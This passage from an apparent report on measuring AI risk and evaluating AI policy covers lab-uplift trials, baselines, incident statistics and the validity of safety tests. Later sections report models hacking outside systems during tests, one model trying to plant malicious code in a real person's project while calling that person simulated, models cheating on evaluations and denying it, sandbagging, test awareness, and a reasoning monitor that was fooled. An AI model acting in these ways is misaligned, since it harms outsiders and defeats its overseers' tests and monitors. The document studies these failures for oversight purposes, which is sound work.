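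Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models' advice was a large part of the problem. They and other researchers from SecureBio and RAND studied the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, starting with the DNA assembly task. Many people in the AI group had ordered several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis had counted them among the 56 who chose the right materials, and because only 12 people completed the task, practical skill had looked like the main obstacle.

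By the new count, only 29 people made their final attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them (41%) succeeded. If all 60 who ordered materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a good plan despite bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Those 25 would also have had to complete the other core tasks. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so the trial is a poor basis for reassurance about today's models.

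Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), another group at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so governments shouldn't rely on attackers' inexperience. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher. But few participants in either group completed all three core tasks, even with the materials supplied.

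Studies that don't involve laboratory work have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Scale Labs, which took part in the study, reports that the best models often did better alone than novices who used them. So people who learn to use the models well may gain more than these novices did.

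The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers models released up to October 2025. It reports that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as "almost five times more likely", which treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54% for the AI group, which is 2.7 times as high.

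These results don't show how many people could carry out the plan. AISI also says its internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. Those findings are more relevant, but AISI had not yet published enough of them for outsiders to compare them with Active Site's.

Laboratory evidence on the newest models is still scarce. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The participants did no laboratory work, and the results were not statistically significant. Reflection is only in the early stages of laboratory trials.

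Novices may also be the wrong group to focus on. A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggests that AI could help experts in neighbouring fields fill gaps in their knowledge. The Active Site trial didn't include these experts, who already have laboratory skills.

After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI-assisted group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts came before anyone had shown how much of the failure was due to bad advice, and the percentages now look low. Repeating the trial would be more informative than collecting another round of forecasts. The METR post proposes running such trials about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million, which is small compared with what developers spend on training, and the post names skilled staff as the main constraint.

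### Estimating the old baseline again

A government that compares its latest estimate with a baseline from two years ago will mix up what the policy did with what everyone has learned since. To separate them, the analyst should estimate the baseline again with present knowledge:

1. Keep the original baseline as published.
2. List the evidence that has arrived since then. Facts that would be true with or without the policy, such as how much current models help novices, belong in both new estimates. Effects of the policy itself, such as orders that a new screening rule has blocked, belong only in the estimate with the policy.
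3. Ask the same people for both estimates at the same time, with the same definition of catastrophe, the same period and the same averaging method.
4. Compare the two new estimates with each other.

The next table shows two invented cases. In both, a government published a baseline in 2026 for the risk in 2028, and then introduced a policy.

| | Models turn out less dangerous than expected | Models turn out more dangerous than expected |
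|---|---|---|
| **Baseline for 2028, published in 2026** | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| **The same baseline, estimated again in 2028** | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| **Estimate for 2028 with the policy** | 0.15% | 0.4% |
| **Apparent change from the published baseline** | Falls by half | Rises by a third |
| **Estimated effect of the policy** | Cuts the risk by a quarter | Cuts the risk by a third |

A minister who looked only at the apparent change would keep the policy in the first case and might scrap it in the second, where it achieved more.

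Hindsight complicates comparisons with a past year. Everyone knows there was no AI catastrophe in 2025, so anyone asked for the chance that one happened that year should answer zero. The analyst should instead ask, "If a thousand years had the same models, attackers and safeguards as 2025, how many would have a catastrophe?" An answer of three means a yearly risk of 0.3%.

Re-estimating the baseline also gives officials a new way to make a policy look more effective. If the estimated risk with the policy is 0.3%, the same as the original baseline, the policy appears to have done nothing. But if the agency raises the baseline to 0.6%, it can say the policy halved the risk. That may be true, because models may have turned out to be more dangerous than expected, but readers can't judge the claim without seeing both baselines and the evidence for the change.

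The original baseline is also worth publishing because it shows what the government believed when it chose the policy, which may have been a sensible choice even if the figure was wrong. Readers can use it to check how accurate the assessors' earlier estimates were, and so how far to trust their new ones.

Assessors can make later revisions easier to check by committing in advance to how they would respond to particular results. Before the Forecasting Research Institute told its panel the actual trial results, it asked how different results would change their estimates. A government could ask this of its assessors before each major study. So could a developer such as Anthropic, which has revised its own risk ratings. If an assessor promised to raise an estimate after a certain result but lowered it instead, readers would know to ask why.

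## Counting incidents and finding what the policy changed

Estimates of risk depend on judgement, so a government may prefer to evaluate a policy by what has happened since it started. It can count the years without a catastrophe, or count smaller incidents, which are more common. Then it has to work out how much of any change the policy caused.

### What quiet years can prove

Suppose catastrophes happen at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of having none in *n* years is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of no catastrophe is

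$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If *n* years pass without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, the chance of at least one catastrophe in those years would have been more than 95%.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly risk that is still plausible |
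|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For short periods, the risk in the table is lower than 3/*n*, because the rate counts every catastrophe and a single year could contain several.

The four years since ChatGPT's release have passed without a catastrophe. That rules out a yearly risk above about 53%, but hardly anyone believed the risk was that high. Supporting a claim that the risk is 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, during which AI would have to stay the same. Developers replace their models every few months, so the lack of a catastrophe in 2023 is weak evidence about the risk in 2027.

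Officials sometimes rely on much smaller probabilities. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. Confirming that judgement from experience would take 300,000 years without such an event.

Showing that a policy has lowered the risk is even harder, because it requires comparing two rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had halved, an analyst would need about 45 catastrophes before the policy and 23 after it. At a risk of 0.2% a year, the first 45 would take more than 22,000 years.

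### How nuclear power and aviation get round the problem

Aviation regulators also set limits too strict to check by counting failures. The American limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues calculate is equivalent to one in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a design met the limit would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to fly that many hours.

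Engineers therefore calculate the risk from the failure rates of components. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe how nuclear analysts combine fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its causes, with event trees, which work forwards from an initial failure to its possible outcomes. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once every ten years, its backup generators fail to start one time in 1,000, and its operators then fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. The yearly chance of an accident by this route is

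$$0.1 \times 0.001 \times 0.1 = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000. Nobody can observe a reactor for 100,000 years, but technicians can test a generator thousands of times.

The calculation can still be wrong if one cause makes several components fail. In 1989, debris from a failed engine disabled all three hydraulic systems of a United Airlines DC-10, which were meant to back each other up.

Analysts can check their calculations against precursor incidents, which are smaller or averted events that share part of the causal path to a catastrophe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme for this since 1979. When something goes wrong at a reactor, the commission's analysts calculate how likely the event was to damage the core, given what had already failed. They count the event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million.

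Adding up these chances gives an estimate of the accident rate. If 100 reactors have ten precursors in a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage, the expected number of accidents that year is 0.001, or 1 in 100,000 per reactor. That would match the calculation from component failures. A much higher figure would suggest that the analysts had left something out of that calculation.

Precursors are also useful as warnings, if people act on them. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators worked out what was happening in time. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators misread the situation and part of the core melted.

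Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses too. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the main confidential reporting system in the United States, and people who promptly report an honest mistake get some protection from penalties. This encourages reporting, but a rise in reports may only mean that pilots have become more willing to make them.

### What AI lacks by comparison

AI has precursor incidents but no good way to weight them. An agent that escapes a test environment has taken a step on one possible path to catastrophe. Nobody knows whether the remaining steps had a one in a hundred or a one in a million chance of following, because nobody has a tested event tree for AI systems escaping control. Ziosi and colleagues note that loss of control has no relevant historical data.

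If incidents aren't weighted by how likely each was to lead to a catastrophe, the count can fall while the risk rises. Suppose that 40 incidents in one year each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. The next year there are 25 incidents, 24 with that same chance and one with a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of catastrophes rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0102, roughly 26 times as high.

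AI safeguards also lack the operating record that pumps and valves have. Ziosi and colleagues say that developers introduced many of them only recently and that some have no sustained record in real use. A failure rate measured on one model may not apply to the next.

Public databases of AI incidents are useful for finding out what can go wrong, but not for measuring how often it does. Many depend on voluntary reports, so they tend to contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most serious ones.

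### Testing a fall from 40 to 25

Suppose a government has a reliable count, and that it falls from 40 incidents in the year before a policy to 25 in the year after. If the incidents are independent and the underlying rate hasn't changed, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about the square root of their total. Dividing the actual difference by this gives

$$z = \frac{40 - 25}{\sqrt{40 + 25}} = \frac{15}{8.06} \approx 1.86$$

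The usual 5% test requires at least 1.96, so the fall is not quite distinguishable from chance. If nothing had really changed, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 6% of the time. An exact calculation, which is better for small counts, gives about 8%.

With 24 incidents instead of 25, *z* would be exactly 2 and the fall would pass the simple test. A minister shouldn't keep or scrap a policy because of one incident, so it is more useful to report the range of effects that the counts allow. The second count is 62.5% of the first, and the 95% range for that ratio is

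$$0.625 \times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/40 + 1/25}} \approx 0.38 \text{ to } 1.03$$

The underlying rate may have fallen by as much as 62% or risen by as much as 3%. A sizeable fall is more likely than no change, but the data don't establish either.

### Counts that rise with searching

In real life, the count also depends on how hard people look for incidents. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed, so without the review the count might have stayed at zero.

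In September Anthropic published a fuller account. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it had found a set that the first search missed, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

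| Search | Transcripts | Incidents | Incidents per million transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 | 3 | 21 |
| Widened search | About 481 million | 4 | 0.008 |

The count rose by a third while the rate fell by a factor of about 2,600, and neither change was due to safer or more dangerous behaviour. The rate fell because most of the added transcripts came from settings where such an incident was unlikely. A better denominator would be the number of hours in which an agent with hacking tools could have reached the internet.

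The analyst also needs to know what share of incidents a search catches. The widened search found all four known incidents, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search. It would be a fairer test if somebody else planted realistic fake incidents among the transcripts. If the search found 59 out of 59, Anthropic could be 95% confident that the search catches at least 95% of incidents like the planted ones.

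Even a perfect search of this size couldn't rule out a catastrophe. Finding no catastrophic event in 481 million transcripts gives an upper bound on the rate of about six per billion. If developers ran ten billion similar sessions in a year, that bound would allow up to 62 catastrophes.

A count of zero incidents from another organisation is equally hard to interpret without knowing how the organisation searched. In *Update on Security at METR* (2026), METR said an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. To compare this result with Anthropic's four incidents, a reader would need to know how many transcripts METR scanned, how it scanned them and how many of the agents had internet access.

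A policy that requires developers to search or report can make its own results look bad. In this invented example, the policy halves the number of incidents but the official count rises by a third:

| | Before the policy | After the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual incidents** | 100 | 50 |
| **Share that developers find and report** | 30% | 80% |
| **Official count** | 30 | 40 |

Disclosures also come in clusters. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described an OpenAI case that closely resembled Anthropic's and came to light within a week of it. A chart by date of disclosure would show a sudden rise in incidents in the summer of 2026, although one of Anthropic's dated from January. Analysts should chart incidents by the date they happened, and expect the counts for the most recent months to be too low until searches have covered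 them.

### What counts as one incident

Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven runs, because four runs with the same target count as one incident. All seven used one outside partner's tests, which were mistakenly connected to the internet. So the count could be seven, four or one, depending on whether the analyst counts runs, incidents or causes.

The incident count for the British tests also depends on what is counted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs. Axios reported 19 attempts by models to hack third parties during British testing. Someone else could count the whole affair as one incident. Nine out of 43 is the most useful of these figures because it has a denominator, though with so few runs the underlying rate could be from about 11% to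 35%.

The fall from 40 to 25 incidents is less convincing when incidents share causes. If each underlying cause produces four incidents on average, the government has counted about ten causes in one year and six in the next. The value of *z* drops from 1.86 to 0.93, and chance would produce a difference this large about 35% of the time.

The count also depends on the severity threshold. In October, a month after reporting that it had found no other cases as serious, Anthropic described four more kinds of unintended action in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It called these significantly less severe, and they included working around restrictions to reach data. A government that counted every unintended action would have a much higher total than one that counted only the serious cases.

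Even the stated cause of an incident can change. In July, Anthropic considered its three incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September it had concluded that the models had behaved in a misaligned way, partly because they had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. A government counting alignment failures could have recorded none in July and three in September from the same events. Analysts should therefore keep a description of each incident, so they can reclassify old cases by the same rules as new ones.

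### Four ways to look for the policy's effect

Even a large and well-measured fall in incidents may have a cause other than the policy. The simplest method compares the figures **before and after** the policy, but many other things may have changed at the same time. The European Commission's new powers began in August 2026, the same month that Anthropic changed its safeguards and monitoring in response to its own incidents. Newer models were also behaving better. In a reconstruction of one incident, they took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. If incidents fall over the following year, a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the fall was due to the Commission's powers.

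Governments also tend to act after a bad year. If the normal rate is 30 incidents a year and a legislature passes a law after a year with 40, incidents will probably fall by about 25% the next year even if the law does nothing.

A comparison **between places or firms** can remove changes that affect everyone. Suppose incidents fall from 40 to 25 at developers covered by a law, and from 20 to 18 at developers that aren't. Dividing one ratio by the other gives

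$$\frac{25/40}{18/20} = \frac{0.625}{0.9} \approx 0.69$$

This comparison suggests that the law cut incidents by about 31%. But it also adds the second group's random variation, and the 95% range runs from a 69% fall to a 56% rise.

Frontier AI also has almost no comparison group. The same few developers serve California, Texas and France, and they usually change a model everywhere at once. If a Californian law makes a model safer in Texas too, a comparison between the two states will show no effect. Developers outside the law are mostly smaller or foreign, so their incidents may follow a different trend. Developers also copy each other, as Anthropic did when it began its search after OpenAI's disclosure.

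The small number of firms also limits how strong the evidence can be. Suppose a rule applies to three of six developers, chosen at random, and those three have the three largest falls in incidents. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so this pattern would occur by chance one time in 20 even if the rule had no effect. This is the clearest result the comparison could give, and it only just reaches the 5% significance level.

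**Staggered start dates** let an analyst check whether incidents fall each time a policy takes effect in a new place. New York's law, for example, starts a year after California's. But a developer that has already changed its practices to comply with California's law has little left to change for New York's, and it may have made those changes before either start date. New York's law could therefore appear ineffective because California's came first.

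Staggering would work better across developers than across states. A regulator that can't inspect six developers at once could choose the order at random and start with a new one every three months. There are 720 possible orders, so a fall in incidents that followed the inspections from developer to developer would be hard to attribute to chance. However, each developer may have too few incidents in three months to show a pattern, and a regulator shouldn't delay an urgent safeguard to get a cleaner experiment.

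Analysts can also compare the outcome with **forecasts recorded in advance**. Before the policy starts, they ask forecasters how many incidents to expect with and without it. This works even when a policy affects every developer at once, but the forecasts have to be accurate. Suppose forecasters expect 60 incidents without the policy (range 35 to 100) and 40 with it (range 20 to 70). A count of 45 would fit both forecasts. Narrower ranges would be hard to justify, given how badly forecasters overestimated the novices in the Active Site trial.

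None of these methods is likely to show on its own what the policy changed. If a government has to choose one, forecasts recorded in advance are probably the most practical, because they are cheap and don't need a comparison group that the policy didn't affect.

### Replaying past incidents

One advantage AI has over aviation is that developers can keep a complete transcript of what an agent did and test whether a new safeguard would have stopped it. Anthropic did this for its three main incidents. The filters on its released Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and the filters on automatic actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

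If a law requires a particular safeguard, replaying old incidents with that safeguard in place gives fairly direct evidence of what the law could prevent, because only the safeguard changes. But three successes out of three are consistent with a safeguard that works only 37% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Developers may also have designed the safeguard with those incidents in mind, and a blocked model may try another route. The analyst should use incidents that the safeguard's designers haven't seen, and check how many of them a developer would have stopped without the law.

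### Harm that moves elsewhere

A policy can reduce incidents at the developers it covers by pushing attackers towards other companies' models or open-weight ones. The net reduction in successful attacks is

$$\text{net reduction} = D \times (1 - m \times r)$$

Here *D* is the number of attacks that the policy stops at covered developers and that would otherwise have succeeded, *m* is the share of those attackers who switch to another model, and *r* is the chance that an attacker who switches succeeds. If the policy stops 100 such attacks, 40% of the attackers switch and half of those succeed, the net reduction is 80 successful attacks.

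The official count would still fall by 100 if it covered only those developers. A company can search its own servers for misuse, but nobody has a central record of what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. Displacement therefore tends to move incidents out of the statistics, which makes the policy look more successful than it is.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) reports that open-weight models are becoming steadily more powerful and more widely used. It sets out 16 technical challenges, including some in monitoring how such models spread and what people do with them. None of this measures how many attackers switch after a new rule, so an analyst should try several values of *m* instead of assuming that it is zero.

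Risk can also move from developers to their contractors. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in an outside partner's tests, so a rule that covered only developers' own test environments could have missed all of them. It would also have given developers a reason to send more of their riskiest tests to partners.

### Safer models, but more of them

Suppose the risk per model halves after a policy starts, while the number of models triples. If the risks add, total risk becomes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times what it was.

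| | Models | Yearly risk per model | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the policy** | 10 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| **Afterwards, with the policy** | 30 | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| **Afterwards, without the policy** | 30 | 0.02% | 0.6% |

A developer could say that its models are twice as safe while a critic says that the public faces 50% more risk, and both could be right. The policy has still halved the risk compared with what it would have been without the policy.

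That conclusion assumes there would have been 30 models either way. Safety rules may also increase the number of models by making people trust AI more. Without the policy, there might have been only 12 models and a total risk of 0.24%, in which case the policy has raised the risk by a quarter.

The number of models is a crude measure of exposure, because one model that runs a million agents may create more risk than ten models that hardly anyone uses. Analysts should also publish incidents per hour of agent work, as aviation authorities do with accidents per flight hour, because that rate is a better guide to whether the technology is becoming safer. They should still publish the total, which is better for judging how much danger the public is in.

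### A plan to fix before the policy starts

With so many reasonable ways to count, a government can nearly always find one that makes its policy look good. It can prevent this by publishing a plan before the policy begins. Here is what one might contain for an invented law that requires developers to isolate and monitor their tests of AI agents:

| Part of the plan | What the government commits to |
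|---|---|
| **Measure** | Cases of unauthorised access to outside systems per million hours of agent testing, dated by when they happened and grouped by cause |
| **Baseline** | A search of the previous two years' transcripts, using the same method and the same planted test cases as later searches |
| **Comparison** | Forecasts with and without the law, recorded before it starts, and inspections that begin at different developers in a random order |
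| **Assessor** | A body that neither wrote the law nor depends on a covered developer for money, with access to all the transcripts |
| **Failure** | After two years, the 95% range rules out a fall of 30% or more |

Every developer has to use the same definitions, because six companies counting incidents by different rules would not give policymakers reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president called it critical for policymakers to have those facts.

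The plan also needs a rule for unclear results, or officials will describe them as successes. In the next table, 80 incidents occurred in the two years before the law, and testing hours and search quality stay the same. The law counts as a success if the whole 95% range is below zero.

| Incidents in the two years after | Change | 95% range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | −56% | −71% to −35% | Success |
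| 60 | −25% | −46% to +5% | Unclear |
| 90 | +13% | −17% to +52% | Failure |

These ranges assume that incidents are independent. If many share a cause, the assessor should count causes rather than incidents, and the ranges will be wider. Even a "success" shows only that incidents fell, so the assessor still needs the comparison with the forecasts before crediting the law.

The government should check in advance whether it will have enough incidents to detect the effect it expects. It would need about 218 incidents before the law and 164 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% cut. At 40 incidents a year, collecting the first 218 would take more than five years. A government that expects a modest effect should therefore count a more common type of incident, or admit that incident counts won't be enough to show whether the law worked and say what other evidence it will use.

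The plan may need to change if AI changes. Mengesha and colleagues recommend revisiting preparations whenever conditions cross signposts that planners agreed on in advance. For the invented law, a signpost might be the first model that can break out of a properly isolated test environment. The assessor should then publish results under both the old plan and the new one, because changing the plan halfway through is also an easy way to hide a failure. One serious incident should trigger an immediate review even if the total is falling, because waiting two years for a verdict would be reckless.

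## What better test results show about risk

Catastrophes are too rare to show whether the risk has fallen, so developers and governments rely partly on tests of models. A new model may show less skill at dangerous tasks than people feared, misbehave less often in simulations, or have safeguards that take longer to defeat. Whether any of these results means a lower risk depends on how well the test matches what happens outside the test.

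### From a score to a risk

*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats a developer's safety framework as a measuring instrument. Social scientists build such instruments for things they can't observe. For example, statisticians infer a prisoner's likelihood of reoffending from criminal history and drug use. Similarly, in the first version of its scaling policy, Anthropic inferred catastrophic risk from a model's abilities, its scores on particular tasks and the results of adversarial testing.

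An instrument is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if different assessors get the same answer from it. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too low is reliable but not valid. Kasirzadeh doubts the validity of safety tests because testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, may be less inventive than real attackers, and can't reproduce everything that happens after release. Models that are each safe alone may also be dangerous together.

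Even a valid test can mislead if, like an unweighted count of incidents, it mixes serious failures with trivial ones.

### Measuring something else

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's and better than that of all but one of the company's other earlier models. Mythos 5 also had the best result yet on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. But in July it took unauthorised actions against real people during a British security test.

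Anthropic later said of similar incidents in its own testing that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting clues about whether it was real. The good scores may have been accurate for the situations in the tests, but they were little evidence of how a model would behave in this one.

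Tests of ability can also measure the wrong thing. In July, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the study cheated and most did not admit it when asked. Cheating is worrying in itself, but it also makes a model look more skilled at the intended task than it is. If testers close the loophole, the next score may fall even though the model is just as skilled.

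### Weak testing and easy tests

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. Models do better with more computing power, but many evaluations cap how much they can use. UK AISI found that raising the cap changes even how fast the most capable models seem to be improving. If a developer gave last year's model ten times as much computing power as this year's model, the newer one could score lower despite being more capable.

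A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2025 exercise, UK AISI tried ten ways of detecting sandbagging in models that colleagues had trained to hide their abilities. The testers couldn't reliably tell these models from models performing normally, although extra training on the tasks usually revealed the hidden abilities.

A test can't measure further gains once models can do nearly everything in it. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR couldn't set a limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks alone couldn't support that judgement, so METR also relied on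 past trends and information from Anthropic.

### Training towards the test

A measure becomes less informative once people aim for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about an earlier Mythos model, includes "Goodharting" among the training risks it covers. A developer can cause this problem without copying the test questions. Training on similar dilemmas was enough to make Claude Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate misleading.

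The usual remedy is to keep some tests out of training. If misbehaviour falls from 20% to 2% on tests that influenced the training but only from 20% to 12% on tests that didn't, the second result is the better guide to how much the model has improved. Anthropic used a held-out test to study biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. More alignment training reduced it, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, had the lowest rates. This is fairly good evidence of a real improvement, but a model may still recognise a held-out test as a test.

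### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model may behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. Hiding a test from a capable model is hard. In April 2026, UK AISI described an agent inside a sealed test environment that worked out the institute's name and inferred who was operating it, despite initial countermeasures.

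Researchers can look for signs that a model is aware it is being tested by reading its written reasoning, questioning it afterwards, or examining its internal activity. These methods can give very different results. In one set of simulations, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but identified that purpose in 45% when researchers asked it what the exercise was for. The 2% figure is probably too low, because a model needn't write down everything it notices, and the 45% figure may be too high, because asking the question can make the model suspicious.

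*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared six open-weight models' internal activity with what they wrote. Each model had an internal pattern that distinguished test questions from real users' messages. Given one of each, the pattern would identify the test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the strength of the pattern barely predicted which answers did show awareness.

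Counting only what models write could therefore miss much of their awareness. However, the pattern may partly reflect differences in subject and style between the test questions and users' messages. The models were also much smaller than frontier models.

Anthropic looks inside its models for awareness of being evaluated. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company found that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how this changes the model's behaviour. That is a serious gap, since readers need to know whether the model would have behaved worse without the awareness, and by how much.

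Developers' figures are also hard to compare, because each developer measures awareness in its own way. A shared benchmark such as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) could help.

### The British replay study

In the most serious case from the July test, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person who was not involved in the exercise. It described this person as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

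Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the person was real and uninvolved. They recreated the moment just before the attack, with simulated tools and no internet access. In the summary that the model used as its memory, they added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating this.

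The additions didn't lower the rate of attack. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

The researchers also asked the model directly about the attack. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it kept attacking when left to work. A test that only asked questions would have made the model look much safer than it was. Five of the six other models in the main comparison showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, although for some the gap nearly disappeared when the researchers reworded the question.

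The team then ran eight models through 100 other simulated security exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver an attack on an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
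| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring, because a model held back by obstacles may attack once it is skilled enough to overcome them. The rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% and then 32% for its successors. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low, since it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

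Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, but the newer ones were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic's held-out test suggests that training explains some of the improvement, but it doesn't show how much.

Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and a model that treats its environment as fake may do things it would otherwise avoid. In Anthropic's reconstruction of an earlier incident, newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated.

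Even so, the British researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. In the real incidents, models also said that their targets were simulated, and they were wrong. Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for this claim, such as that the person used AI coding tools, which many programmers do.

### Separating better behaviour from awareness

A simple calculation shows how much awareness could distort a comparison between two models. The observed rate of misbehaviour is

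$$m = (1 - a) \times u + a \times k$$

Here *a* is the share of runs in which the model is aware of the test, *u* is how often it misbehaves when unaware, and *k* is how often it misbehaves when aware. If the model always behaves when aware, *k* is zero and *u* = *m* / (1 − *a*).

Suppose that observed misbehaviour falls from 10% to 2% between two models, while awareness rises from 20% to 60% of runs. With 1,000 runs each and *k* = 0, the results are:

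| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| **Aware runs** | 200 | 600 |
| **Unaware runs** | 800 | 400 |
| **Runs with misbehaviour** | 100 | 20 |
| **Misbehaviour in all runs** | 10% | 2% |
| **Misbehaviour in unaware runs** | 12.5% | 5% |

The headline rate fell fivefold, but the rate in runs where the model was unaware of being tested fell by only a little more than half. The second rate is the better guide to ordinary use, where models seldom think they are in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models showed awareness of being in a simulation 0.76% of the time during the company's internal use.

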